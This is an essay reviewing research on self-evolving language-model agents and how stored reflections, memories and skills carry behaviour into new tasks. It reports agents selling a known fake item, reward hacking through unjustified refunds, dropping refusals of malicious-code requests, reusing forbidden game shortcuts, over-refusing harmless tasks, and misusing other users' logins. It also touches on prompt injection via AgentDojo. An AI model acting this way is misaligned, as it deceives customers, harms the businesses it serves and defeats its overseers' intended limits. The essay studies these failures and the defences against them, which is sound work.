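Language-model agents began to store criticism of their own work with the system that Shinn, Berman and colleagues presented in *Reflexion* (2023). Reflexion uses a model in each of three roles, although a simple rule can replace the second:

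- The actor attempts the task.
- The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
- The self-reflection model reads the attempt and the score, and writes what went wrong and what to do differently.

The actor then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The memory usually holds one to three reflections so that they fit in the prompt.

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts, while an agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, adding reflections improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent its previous attempt. The models are long out of date, but many later systems use the idea.

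Shinn and colleagues used reflections mainly to retry the same task. In ALFWorld, they reset the room before each new attempt, so a note about where to find the spatula was still correct. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether reflections carry over to other environments.

The evaluator also influences what the self-reflection model writes. If the score measures only success, which in a trading game usually means profit, the model has to explain how to succeed and may leave out anything else that mattered.

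### The counterfeit necklace

Tan and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Dealer's Life 2, the pawn-shop game. Cradle bought a jewelled necklace without an estimate of its value. When it tried to sell the necklace, a customer rejected its price and called the item fake, and a warning window later confirmed this. A buyer who urgently needed the necklace then offered $11,400. GPT-4o noted that the necklace was fake but that the profit would be substantial, and accepted. The profit was 145%, which implies that Cradle had paid about $4,650.

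This was good play by the game's standards. The agent had instructions to prioritise profit, and all nine measures of its performance were financial. No item in the five runs made a larger profit than the fake necklace, which was sold in the run with the highest total profit, so it probably contributed to Cradle's best result. The only drawback Tan and colleagues mention is a risk to the character's reputation in the game.

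They do not report that Cradle stored a lesson from the sale, and its summaries seem to last for only one task. The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose that an agent with a lasting memory made the same sale and stored one of these reflections:

- **Tied to the game:** "In Dealer's Life 2, selling an item that the game has marked as fake can still pay. The only cost is some of the shop's reputation in the game."
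- **General:** "A complaint that an item is fake is no reason to withdraw it. Find a buyer in a hurry and take the best offer."

The agent later manages a real jeweller's online shop, and its task is to sell the remaining stock. One customer has returned a gold necklace with a note saying it is only gold-plated. Another needs a gold necklace by Saturday for a wedding.

The agent could retrieve either reflection, because both are about selling something that may be fake. The backbone model has good reason to ignore the one tied to the game, which names the game and describes a downside that exists only there. The general one looks like ordinary sales advice. An agent that follows it might offer the returned necklace to the wedding customer as gold, without mentioning the note.

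This time, a real person would buy something that had been falsely described, and the jeweller could be liable. But the shop's software would record a completed sale at a good price, so a test that measured only sales would count the reflection as helpful.

The general reflection combines a technique with a norm. Buyers in a hurry probably bargain less in both places, so the technique could improve the agent's sales. If the agent keeps or deletes reflections according to their effect on sales, the bad norm may stay in memory because it is stored with a useful technique.

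The reflection also leaves out the reason for the original sale. Cradle's developers had told the agent to prioritise profit. The jeweller may never have told it to do so, but the agent could still act as if the jeweller had, because its memory recorded what it did under the developers' instruction but not the instruction itself.

### One refund that changed later decisions

A single rewarded incident can change an agent's later conduct, at least within one job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent handled 100 rounds of requests, storing its experience as it went. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests and measured how often it responded unsafely, counting actions against the business's interests as unsafe.

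The agent's conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score in a way that defeats its purpose. The business wanted to satisfy customers without giving unjustified refunds. The exact size of the change is uncertain because there were only ten test requests at a time, but the logs contain a plausible cause.

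Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a person with a gunshot wound only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

None of the seven models they tested gave an unsafe response without the histories. With them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe responses in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these figures measure how strongly a misleading memory can affect a model, but not how often an agent would write such a memory on its own.

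In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect its own experience over three rounds of repairing real software and summarising useful strategies. They then gave it requests for malicious code.

| | Before the repairs | With the stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

This looks more like a general loss of caution than like copying one bad example, because the strategies came from ordinary software repairs. In the remaining runs, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success.

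How far a model follows a misleading memory also depends on its training. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reward-hacking test from Shao and colleagues on six models, before and after training them on problems that the models had set for themselves. Resistance to misleading memories fell in five of the six. It fell from 56.1% to 29.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.0% to 34.1% for Qwen3-8B.

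When another model reviewed each training step and gave feedback, the resistance of these two models after training was 53.7% and 73.2%. This suggests that replacing an agent's backbone model could change how it acts on the same memories.

### Harmless tasks can reduce caution

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could make an agent less safe. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3 as backbone models. The agents first completed harmless tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household and stored workflows or lessons from them. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests in the same kind of environment.

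In one version of the experiment, the agents had a fixed memory of workflows. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three of the models carried out.

| Model | Web requests, before | Web requests, after | Household requests, before | Household requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |

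The web results come from BrowserART, a test of browser agents. A second web test showed smaller increases, of about 2 to 7 percentage points. All seven models became less safe on all three tests.

In another version, the agents kept adding lessons to their memory as they worked. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed above its original level for every model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Retrieving more lessons at once also made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless on its own.

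Lengthening a prompt can affect a model whatever the added text contains, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with the lessons. The increase with the lessons therefore came mainly from their content.

Some of the change may have been in the agents' abilities rather than their norms. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In some, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. These made up 5% of the cases for GPT-4o on the web, but 38.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household. In other cases, the lessons contained general procedures, such as opening something and placing an object inside, which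 may also have made the agent more capable.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence of a change in conduct. They added memories from 50 harmful tasks to those from harmless ones. When the added memories included refusals, the rate of harmful actions rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Greater competence cannot explain this result. Memories of refusing seem to have made the agents cautious even on harmless tasks, much as memories of acting had made them more willing to carry out harmful ones.

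### When success is the wrong test of a lesson

The necklace sale and the refund both looked like successes to the agent, which may make them more likely to influence its later behaviour. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) compared lessons from successes and failures in three agent designs, all built on Qwen3.5-27B. Lessons from successes transferred better to new tasks, perhaps because they included a complete sequence of actions that worked.

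However, the fact that a lesson worked once shows only that it can be useful, not that the agent is allowed to use it elsewhere. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers. They point out that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent applies it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original conditions justified. They present this as one way agents might drift, and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

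According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), earlier memory systems for agents in simulated or physical worlds generally pass on selected experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

Shao and colleagues' closest example to a change of setting involves an agent that made a tool for finding personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical data, the tool missed ages and postal codes, which can help to identify a patient. Although the tool was code rather than a reflection, it carried a judgement about what counts as private from one kind of work to another. The researchers chose the case by hand, so it shows that such an error is possible but not how common it is.

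Games provide some evidence that questionable conduct can persist once an agent has found it useful. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added forbidden shortcuts to text-based games. They had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each play 20 series of ten Wordle games, with a full record of the earlier games in each series. The models often took several games to find the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

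Part of this is technique, because a model that has found a shortcut once can find it more easily next time. Some series may also have contained more cheating because the model was more inclined to cheat from the start. The experiment does not separate these explanations from the effect of remembering that cheating had worked.

### From one kind of task to another

The experiments differ in how far the stored experience had to travel.

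| Experiment | Source of the memory | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, histories and refunds | One job, such as customer service | New requests in the same job |
| Shao and colleagues, software | Ordinary software repairs | Requests for malicious code |
| Zhao and colleagues, web | Harmless tasks on websites | Harmful requests on websites |
| Zhao and colleagues, household | Harmless household tasks | Harmful household requests |
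| Roth and colleagues | Earlier games of Wordle | Later games of Wordle |
| Kim and colleagues | Five coding benchmarks | A sixth coding benchmark, for success only |

None of these experiments transfers a lesson from a game to an application. Those that come closest to testing conduct change the requests from harmless to harmful but keep the agent on the same general kind of work. The one that transfers lessons between the least similar tasks does so across coding benchmarks, and it measures whether the agent succeeds, not whether it behaves well.

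If a norm moved from Dealer's Life 2 to a jeweller's shop, the software, purpose and stakes would all change at once. The general reflection could still apply because it mentions none of these, but it might have much less influence on a model that can see it is dealing with real customers.

### Would the model know that it was only a game?

The main reason for doubt is that models know a great deal about games. People write about robbing trains in Red Dead Redemption 2 without endorsing robbery in real life, and a model that has read such discussions should be able to make the same distinction. Cradle's prompts for that game begin by identifying the game the model is helping to play, so it might write "in this game, fakes still sell" rather than a general rule about fakes.

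A model's conduct also seems to depend heavily on the situation. Roth and colleagues found that a model's willingness to use one kind of forbidden shortcut did not predict its willingness to use another. GLM-5.1, for example, looked up hidden answers in 10% of its runs, but in two-player games it read private information about its opponent in 60%. This suggests that a model can cheat in one setting without adopting cheating as a general policy, though it isn't a direct test of carry-over because the models carried no memories from one kind of game to the other.

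Recognising a game while playing it may not help later. The model that writes the reflection can see the game, but the model that reads it in another program may have only a sentence about complaints and eager buyers. If the reflection or a later summary leaves out the source, the reading model has to judge the advice on its content. A misleading prompt could make this harder, as when Cradle's developers left an instruction to imagine playing Red Dead Redemption 2 in a prompt for CapCut.

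The results from Shao and colleagues are also a reason not to rely too much on the model's judgement. A gunshot wound is an obvious emergency, yet a history of successful reassurance still influenced the response. But that history came from the agent's own medical work, so relying on it was more reasonable than relying on a note about a pawn-shop game would be.

Telling a model to treat its memories with caution helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use memories for reference and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe responses in their reward-hacking cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. That instruction was a general warning. A note that a memory came from a game might work better, since it would give the model a specific reason to doubt the advice.

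Less obvious cases may be more likely to cause trouble. A current model would probably recognise that selling a fake necklace to a real customer is fraud, even if its memory contained advice to do it. It would have less reason to question advice such as "complaints rarely matter" or "take the risk, since you can always try again". The second is often sound in a game with saved positions, but an agent in a mail program can't reload after sending a message to the wrong person.

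## Do applicability conditions keep skills in their place?

An applicability condition, stored with a skill, sets out when an agent may use it. The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh described skills for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They called these skills options and gave each one three parts:

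- The initiation set is the set of states in which the option may start.
- The policy chooses the actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition gives the probability, in each state, that the option stops there.

For the skill of hitching a horse in Red Dead Redemption 2, the initiation set would contain the states in which the horse is close enough to the post. The policy would hold down E, and the termination condition would stop the policy once the horse was at rest at the post.

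An entry in Voyager's or Cradle's library explicitly records only the policy.

| Part of an option | Voyager | Cradle |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may start | No field, though some programs check the inventory | No field |
| What it does | A JavaScript program | A Python function that uses the keyboard and mouse |
| When it stops | When the program ends or crashes | When the function ends, for example after 20 steps of `follow` |

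Both agents use similarity instead of an initiation set to determine where a skill can start. An initiation set contains states of one environment, so a skill from Dealer's Life 2 can't start in Outlook unless someone adds an Outlook screen to its set. With similarity, a skill can by default start anywhere its description resembles the task.

### The skill imitation trap

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, studied agents that retrieve a skill resembling the current task when the task needs a different tool. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards the wrong tool just before it acted:

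margin = (highest logit for a similar but wrong tool) − (highest logit for the right tool or for calling none)

A logit is the raw score a language model gives to a possible next token. Each extra unit makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. A positive margin means the wrong tool has a higher logit than the right one.

The margin was 7.31 with no retrieved skills and 10.71 with two skills taken from successful runs. Lin and colleagues call this the skill imitation trap. The model's tendency to copy a procedure grows with the number of successful ones it sees, even where none applies. When they added information about each skill's limits, the margin fell to 2.26, and the agents called the wrong tool much less often.

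Much of that fall did not come from the content of the limits. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text lowered the margin to 6.60, and adding more procedural text lowered it to 5.14. Information about limits therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement. A margin of 2.26 is still positive, so the model still leaned towards the wrong tool, though less strongly.

The model seems to have used the added information. Lin and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but blocked the model's attention to those words, so it could not use them when choosing a tool. The margin rose by 3.45, while blocking other text of the same length had no such effect. They report that this reversed 69.4% of the trap's effect, but 3.45 is only about 41% of the difference between 10.71 and 2.26. The two figures may come from different sets of examples.

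### What the boundary fields do

Lin and colleagues' boundary-aware skill memory stores seven fields for each skill, three describing the procedure and four describing its limits. The following is an invented entry for `process_dialog`, the pawn-shop skill that clicks the first option in a dialog.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the game moving when a dialog appears |
| Procedure | Click the first option |
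| Tools | Mouse |
| Applicability conditions | A dialog blocks the shop, and the answer doesn't matter |
| Risk cues | The dialog mentions a price or an offer |
| Avoidance rules | Don't click the first option if it would close a deal |
| Recovery notes | If the same dialog comes back, read every option before clicking |

The fields affect the agent's choice at several points:

1. A model writes the skills in advance from logs of earlier runs. A successful run supplies the goal, procedure and tools. A similar failed run, if there is one, helps the model write the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes.
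2. Retrieval ranks skills by similarity of meaning and by how far their tools, goals and steps overlap with those of the current task.
3. The prompt always includes the procedure of a retrieved skill. It includes the boundary fields only if they overlap enough with the current situation.
4. A checker compares the action that the model proposes with the conditions and avoidance rules of the matching skills. A single violation is enough to block or revise the action. Code makes the comparison where it can, and a language model judges ambiguous cases.
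5. If an action fails, the agent gets a hint based on the recovery notes.

Comparing tools would help much less with an agent like Cradle. In the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used, a skill for sending money and a skill for playing a song call different functions, but Cradle would use the mouse and keyboard for both.

### Do the fields improve results?

Lin and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on 168 tasks from AppWorld, the set of nine simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

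| Model | No memory | Procedures only | Procedures and applicability conditions | All seven fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Applicability conditions on their own made almost no difference on average (50.0%, compared with 49.7% for procedures only). They helped one model, left two unchanged, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score below its score with no memory.

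Every model did best with all seven fields. The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points is for Qwen3-14B with all seven fields over the same model with no memory. The gain from using all seven fields instead of procedures only ranged from 1.8 points, which is three tasks, to 10.7 points.

On BFCL, a benchmark of 800 multi-turn function-calling tasks, the full set of fields beat procedures alone by about 5 points for the two smaller models and by less than half a point for the two larger ones. Procedures alone had lowered the smaller models' scores and raised the larger models'. The skill imitation trap may therefore harm larger models less, although Lin and colleagues measured the margin only on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

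The ablations suggest that recovering from mistakes mattered at least as much as avoiding them. Qwen3-8B completed 36.3% of the AppWorld tasks with the full system. With the boundary fields in its prompt but no repair step after failures, it completed 29.2%, about the same as with no memory. With repair but no boundary fields, it completed 25.6%. Removing only the avoidance rules made no difference on AppWorld and lowered the BFCL score by 0.9 points. An agent can't rely on repair in every environment, because some mistakes, such as permanently deleting 2,140 messages, can't be undone.

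### Measuring where a skill helps

A written condition is a model's guess about where a skill works. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each skill's effect on each task. Its system, ASSAY, runs an agent 12 times on each of 15 practice tasks, with a different random selection of skills each time. A skill's effect on a task is the success rate in runs with the skill minus the success rate in runs without it.

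For a new task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar practice tasks and averages a skill's effects on them, giving more weight to closer matches. It hides the skill if the average is too low. In an invented example with only two practice tasks, a skill has an effect of +0.5 on the first and −0.6 on the second. If the new task is much closer to the second, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the predicted effect would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.38. ASSAY would probably hide the skill for this task and keep it for others.

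One skill was an instruction to check that the names in a note matched the agent's contacts before requesting money. Its measured effect was +0.50 on a task about sharing expenses and −0.67 on a task that needed only one app. The average effect over all the practice tasks was −0.03, so judging the skill by its average would have hidden this difference.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 103 skills they measured for GPT-5.1 had effects that varied this way, with a gap of over 0.40 between a skill's best and worst task. This is weak evidence because each skill appeared in only about five of the 12 runs of a task, and with so few runs, chance alone could easily produce a gap that wide.

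The effect on success is more convincing. GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of AppWorld's harder tasks with no skills, 49.9% with an unfiltered library and 66.4% with the full ASSAY system, which also includes five handwritten templates. In a control experiment, hiding the skills with the best predicted effects lowered performance by 4.7 points, so the gain didn't come simply from shortening the prompt.

ASSAY also allows a rough comparison between measured effects and written conditions. In a separate step, a model splits a skill with mixed effects into two versions, each with its own written trigger. Together with removing and merging other skills, this added 2.0 points on AppWorld's normal tasks. Hiding skills task by task then added another 7.5 points.

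*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps written conditions but revises them after failures. The agent always sees one general skill and at most one specialist skill. Each specialist has a scope, which describes the tasks it suits. A language model compares the current task with these scopes and picks one specialist or none. After a failure, another model decides whether the skill's instructions were at fault or the agent had the wrong skill. If the agent had the wrong skill, the model changes the scope and leaves the instructions alone. A new specialist can join the library only if its scope gets it selected for enough of the intended tasks and, in a check, for none from other groups.

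This raised average success across five benchmarks by 14.9 to 23.8 points over using no skill, depending on the model, and by 4.0 to 6.8 points over the best competing method. Feng and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing a specialist from the finished library, with three models on three of the benchmarks. The table shows the average change across those nine combinations.

| How the agent chose a specialist | Change from the full system |
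|---|---|
| By the scope it had on joining the library | −1.2 points |
| Loaded every specialist at once | −3.9 points |
| Used no specialist | −7.1 points |
| At random | −9.3 points |

Using a random specialist was worse than using none in seven of the nine cases, which suggests that a misplaced skill often does harm. Most of the benefit of a scope was present when the skill joined the library, and later revisions added about a point. Revisions may have helped more during training, because success fell by 5.5 points on average when Feng and colleagues froze the scopes throughout training.

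### Removing and repairing skills

Other systems try to maintain the library as a whole. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term library drift for a growing collection of skills that leaves an agent worse off than having none. Their system limits the library to 50 active skills, gives the model guidance on writing new ones, and retires any skill that has a poor record after at least 100 uses. On hard programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate rose from 25.8% to 58.4% over 100 rounds.

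Retirement may not account for much of the gain, because none of the eight variants tested simply switched it off. Retiring skills after only 20 uses left two active skills and took the agent's performance slightly below its starting point. Letting a model decline every retrieved skill seems to have helped a lot. The agent gained 32.8 points with that option and 7.7 points when it always received the top-ranked skill.

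A skill's overall record can hide the environment where it fails. Zhang and colleagues score a skill by subtracting its failures from its successes and dividing by its uses, and they retire it if the score is −0.10 or below. If `process_dialog` worked in 80 of 90 uses in the pawn-shop game and failed in all 10 uses in a mail program, its score would be (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.60, and it would stay in the library. The score would be even higher if the agent had mistaken an emptied folder for a success.

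*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats each skill as a contract that lists what must be true before the skill runs, what it does and produces, how to check the result, and the known ways it can fail. The planner drops any skill whose preconditions don't hold, however relevant its description looks. It also joins two skills only if the output of the first is valid input for the second. Between tasks, the system merges duplicates, repairs or retires faulty skills, and adds missing checks.

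SkillOps completed 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. Without the contracts, its score fell to 72.2%. Other agents gained between 0 and 2.9 points when they used a library that SkillOps had cleaned up, so most of SkillOps's advantage seems to come from its planner.

These scores are a limited guide to real use. Song and colleagues counted a plan as correct only if it exactly matched a stored sequence of actions, and they gave the agents the correct objects and places to use in the plan. The preconditions were also written so that a program could compare them with the state of the household. An agent that sees only a screen would first have to work out that state from the image.

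### What a skill file can enforce

Many current agents use a simpler format. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file. The file opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow. One example describes a skill that extracts text and tables from PDF files and fills in forms, which the agent should use for PDFs, forms or document extraction.

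The agent chooses a skill by its description and reads the instructions only afterwards. A warning such as "not for confirmation dialogs" can therefore affect the choice only if it is in the description. If it is in the instructions, the agent may still read it in time to stop.

The format doesn't force a model to follow the description. A file can also include a compatibility note, such as the product it was designed for, but this is free text. The official validation tool checks the header and the naming rules, so a skill with a false or dangerously broad description can pass. An experimental field called `allowed-tools` lists tools that are approved in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the skill can still call any tool not on the list, subject to the user's general permission settings.

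Better descriptions help an agent choose between skills. *Skill++* (2026) rewrites the description of each new skill after comparing it with similar ones in the library. This nearly eliminated cases in which a new skill displaced the one the agent needed, and halved the cases in which generic or duplicate skills took up the available places. It could also reduce skill shadowing, but even with a clearer description of `process_dialog`, the agent would still have to judge whether a particular answer matters.

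A condition on opening a skill also wouldn't have prevented the error in the customs-duties task, because the agent opened no skill. *The Regression Tax* examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about US Treasury documents correctly without a skill library and wrongly with one. In 14 of them, the agent had opened no skill, and other evidence suggested that the skill descriptions caused the error. In 59, it had opened a skill and then used the wrong table, definition or other input.

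### Boundaries in a new environment

Limits learned from failures can cover only the kinds of failure that have happened. In the invented entry for `process_dialog`, the risk cues mention prices and offers because a wrong click in the pawn-shop game costs money. The agent would not learn from that game to watch for "delete permanently".

Boundary-aware skill memory could make this worse, because it leaves boundary fields out of the prompt when they have little in common with the current situation. A warning about prices has little in common with a dialog about deleting mail, so the agent might see "click the first option" without any of the limits. The checker could still catch the mistake, but only if it identified this answer as important.

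Learning from more failures doesn't necessarily produce a broader warning. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words through repeated repairs. Some of the rules had fixed real failures but concerned particular cells, such as P6 and Q6, so they are unlikely to help with another spreadsheet, let alone another program.

ASSAY has a similar problem. Its weights always add up to 1, so it predicts an effect even when the nearest practice task is very different. An agent that had practised only in games would still get a prediction for a mail program. Distant comparisons can sometimes be useful. ASSAY improved results on AppWorld's harder tasks, even though 69.1% of them had an average similarity below 0.5 to their eight nearest practice tasks. But the practice tasks and the harder tasks came from the same simulator, and the agent acted by writing code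 in both.

The other evidence also comes from familiar settings. Feng and colleagues left whole groups of household tasks out of training and found that three models still did fairly well on them, but the household and the available actions stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also tested ASSAY on simulated customer service, where GPT-4.1 improved from 68.0% to 73.9% and two other models gained nothing. They give conflicting accounts of whether the skills came from customer service or from AppWorld, so the result can't count as a test of carry-over.

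Even a good condition can go out of date in a familiar program. *Dynamic Agent Skills* points out that a skill can remain valid in form but become wrong in practice when the tools around it change. An update that swapped the order of two buttons would do this to `process_dialog`.

In a new environment, a condition that lists where a skill is allowed is safer than one that lists known dangers. "Use only for story dialogs in Dealer's Life 2" rules out Outlook even if nobody has foreseen what could go wrong there. Such a condition works like an initiation set, provided something enforces it.

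### Conditions that code can check

A program can enforce some conditions without relying on the model's judgment. In Claude Code, a skill's author can list file patterns so that the agent loads the skill automatically only when working with matching files. The author can also allow only the user to start a skill, which the documentation recommends for actions with side effects, such as deploying software or sending a message.

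Code can also check assumptions that an author wrote in ordinary prose. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a skill's assumptions about software packages, online services and settings, and turns them into tests. The system raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model, it detected 76% of the known relevant changes.

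If an agent works through the screen, its software could check the active window before running a skill, because the operating system can report which program will receive the next click or key press. If `process_dialog` were stored with the name of its game, the software could compare that name with the active program and refuse to run the skill in Outlook. Nobody appears to have published a test of this safeguard, but its logic is easy to compare with that of a condition the model reads.

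| Situation | The model reads "only if the answer doesn't matter" | Code checks that the game's window is active |
|---|---|---|
| Story dialog in the game | Runs | Runs |
| Customer's offer in the game | Stops, if the model sees that the answer matters | Runs, wrongly |
| Permanent deletion in Outlook | Stops, if the model sees that the answer matters | Stops |
| Harmless notice in Outlook | Runs | Stops, needlessly |

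The window check reliably identifies which game or application the agent is in, but doesn't test the situation there. It wouldn't prevent the accidental dismount in Red Dead Redemption 2, because the agent is in the right game and only its distance to the post is wrong. Using both conditions would cover more cases than either alone, but would also block the harmless notice.

A condition that the model reads is also easier to manipulate than a check on which program owns the window, which text in an email can't change. Lin and colleagues tested their agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. With Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no memory, 10.0% with procedures and 10.5% with applicability conditions added. They suggest that malicious text can appear to satisfy a condition, but the difference between 10.0% and 10.5%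 is too small to establish this, and using all seven fields together lowered the rate to 5.9%.

In a browser, a window check would have to include the web address, because a game may be open in one tab and a mail program in another. Another program can also take over the active window between the check and the click, so the software should check again before each action in a longer skill.

Reflections are harder to control this way because using one doesn't involve a function call that a program could block. The agent's software has to check a reflection earlier, when it decides what to put in the prompt. That check needs a reliable record of where the reflection came from, which a reflection written as general advice may not contain.

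## Do provenance tags help?

An agent's software can keep advice learned in a game out of a mail program only if it can identify where the advice came from. A provenance tag, kept with a stored entry, records where, when and on what evidence the agent made that entry.

Provenance tags work very well when software enforces them, and fairly well with some models that only read them. But researchers have mostly tested tags that show how much to trust an entry, because they wanted to stop hostile content. A lesson from a game can contain nothing hostile and still be wrong for a mail program.

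### What a tag should record

The following is an invented tag for the pop-up skill from the farming game, where pressing Enter clears a harmless message.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | The farming game, version 1.6 |
| Task | Water the field |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Evidence of success | The message disappeared in 14 of 14 uses, according to the agent's own model |
| Derived from | Episodes 31, 34 and 40 |
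| Known to hold in | The farming game only |

The environment field is a fact about the past, while the last field limits future use.

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill service, sold by the company Zep AI, that has most of these fields. Each claim in a skill cites the events that support it. The service also grades the evidence that an attempt succeeded, and accepts new skills only from successes that a tool, an authorised person or an external system has confirmed. The 14 successes in the invented tag would not qualify, because only the agent's own model judged them. If a skill comes from a single attempt and its retries, its stated range can't go beyond the tools and environments of that attempt.

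People can easily infer too much from some metadata fields. For example, all 163 skills in the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes have a version number, but the number doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the skill.

A count of successes has a similar weakness, because 14 successes in one game are no evidence about a mail program. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a memory system at IBM that counts how many separate lessons support each guideline. One well-supported guideline was to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the guideline.

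### Filters, visible labels and checks

A tag has no effect until a program or a model reads it. This can happen when the agent searches its memory, when the model reads its prompt, or just before the agent acts.

| Where the tag takes effect | Effect on the pop-up skill in the mail program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at retrieval | The model never sees the skill | It also hides skills that would have helped |
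| Text in the prompt | The model sees that the skill comes from a game | The model may ignore the tag |
| Check before an action | The software blocks the key press | The software must work out which memory led to the action |

Zep's service lets a search specify an environment, and then filters out any skill whose recorded range doesn't match, however relevant its description looks. Specifying the environment is optional, and a search that omits it isn't filtered this way. Chalef and colleagues found that skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points, but this doesn't show that the filter works, because in their main benchmarks the agents chose skills from a list instead of searching, and repeated the tasks that the skills came from.

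The evidence on tags that the model reads is better. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that serves several people from one memory. The study replaced the current user's login for one app with another user's valid login and measured how often agents used it. Naming the owner within each stored note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. This is one of the closest parallels to carrying a skill from a game into an application, because no attacker was involved and the stored item was genuine but belonged to a different context.

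Provenance tags reduced the misuse of other users' logins, and their wording affected how much. Seven models used the wrong account in 209 of 245 runs when the memory described the logins as the current user's records and included an invitation to use them. A tag naming the owner at the end of each line reduced this to 116 runs, and adding a sentence explaining that earlier sessions had sometimes served other users reduced it to 47. The tag alone stopped the misuse completely in Grok 4.7 but made almost no difference in gpt-oss-120b. A tag with the wrong owner's name brought back much of the misuse, so an inaccurate tag can be about as bad as no tag.

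In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came once from the user and once from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party reporting the user's home city. They then gave seven models a memory of the claim and a task that depended on it.

| What the model received | Acted without permission | Acted correctly with permission |
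|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a label and rules for using it | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source, the label and the rules | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The lowest label on every claim, with the rules | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Mentioning the source helped much less here than naming the owner of a login did. This is probably because another person's name is an obvious mismatch, whereas the model needs a rule to know what a third party's report may justify. A note that a skill comes from a farming game probably needs a rule too, since some game skills would be useful elsewhere. In the last row, labelling everything as untrusted also blocked useful actions, so it doesn't solve the problem.

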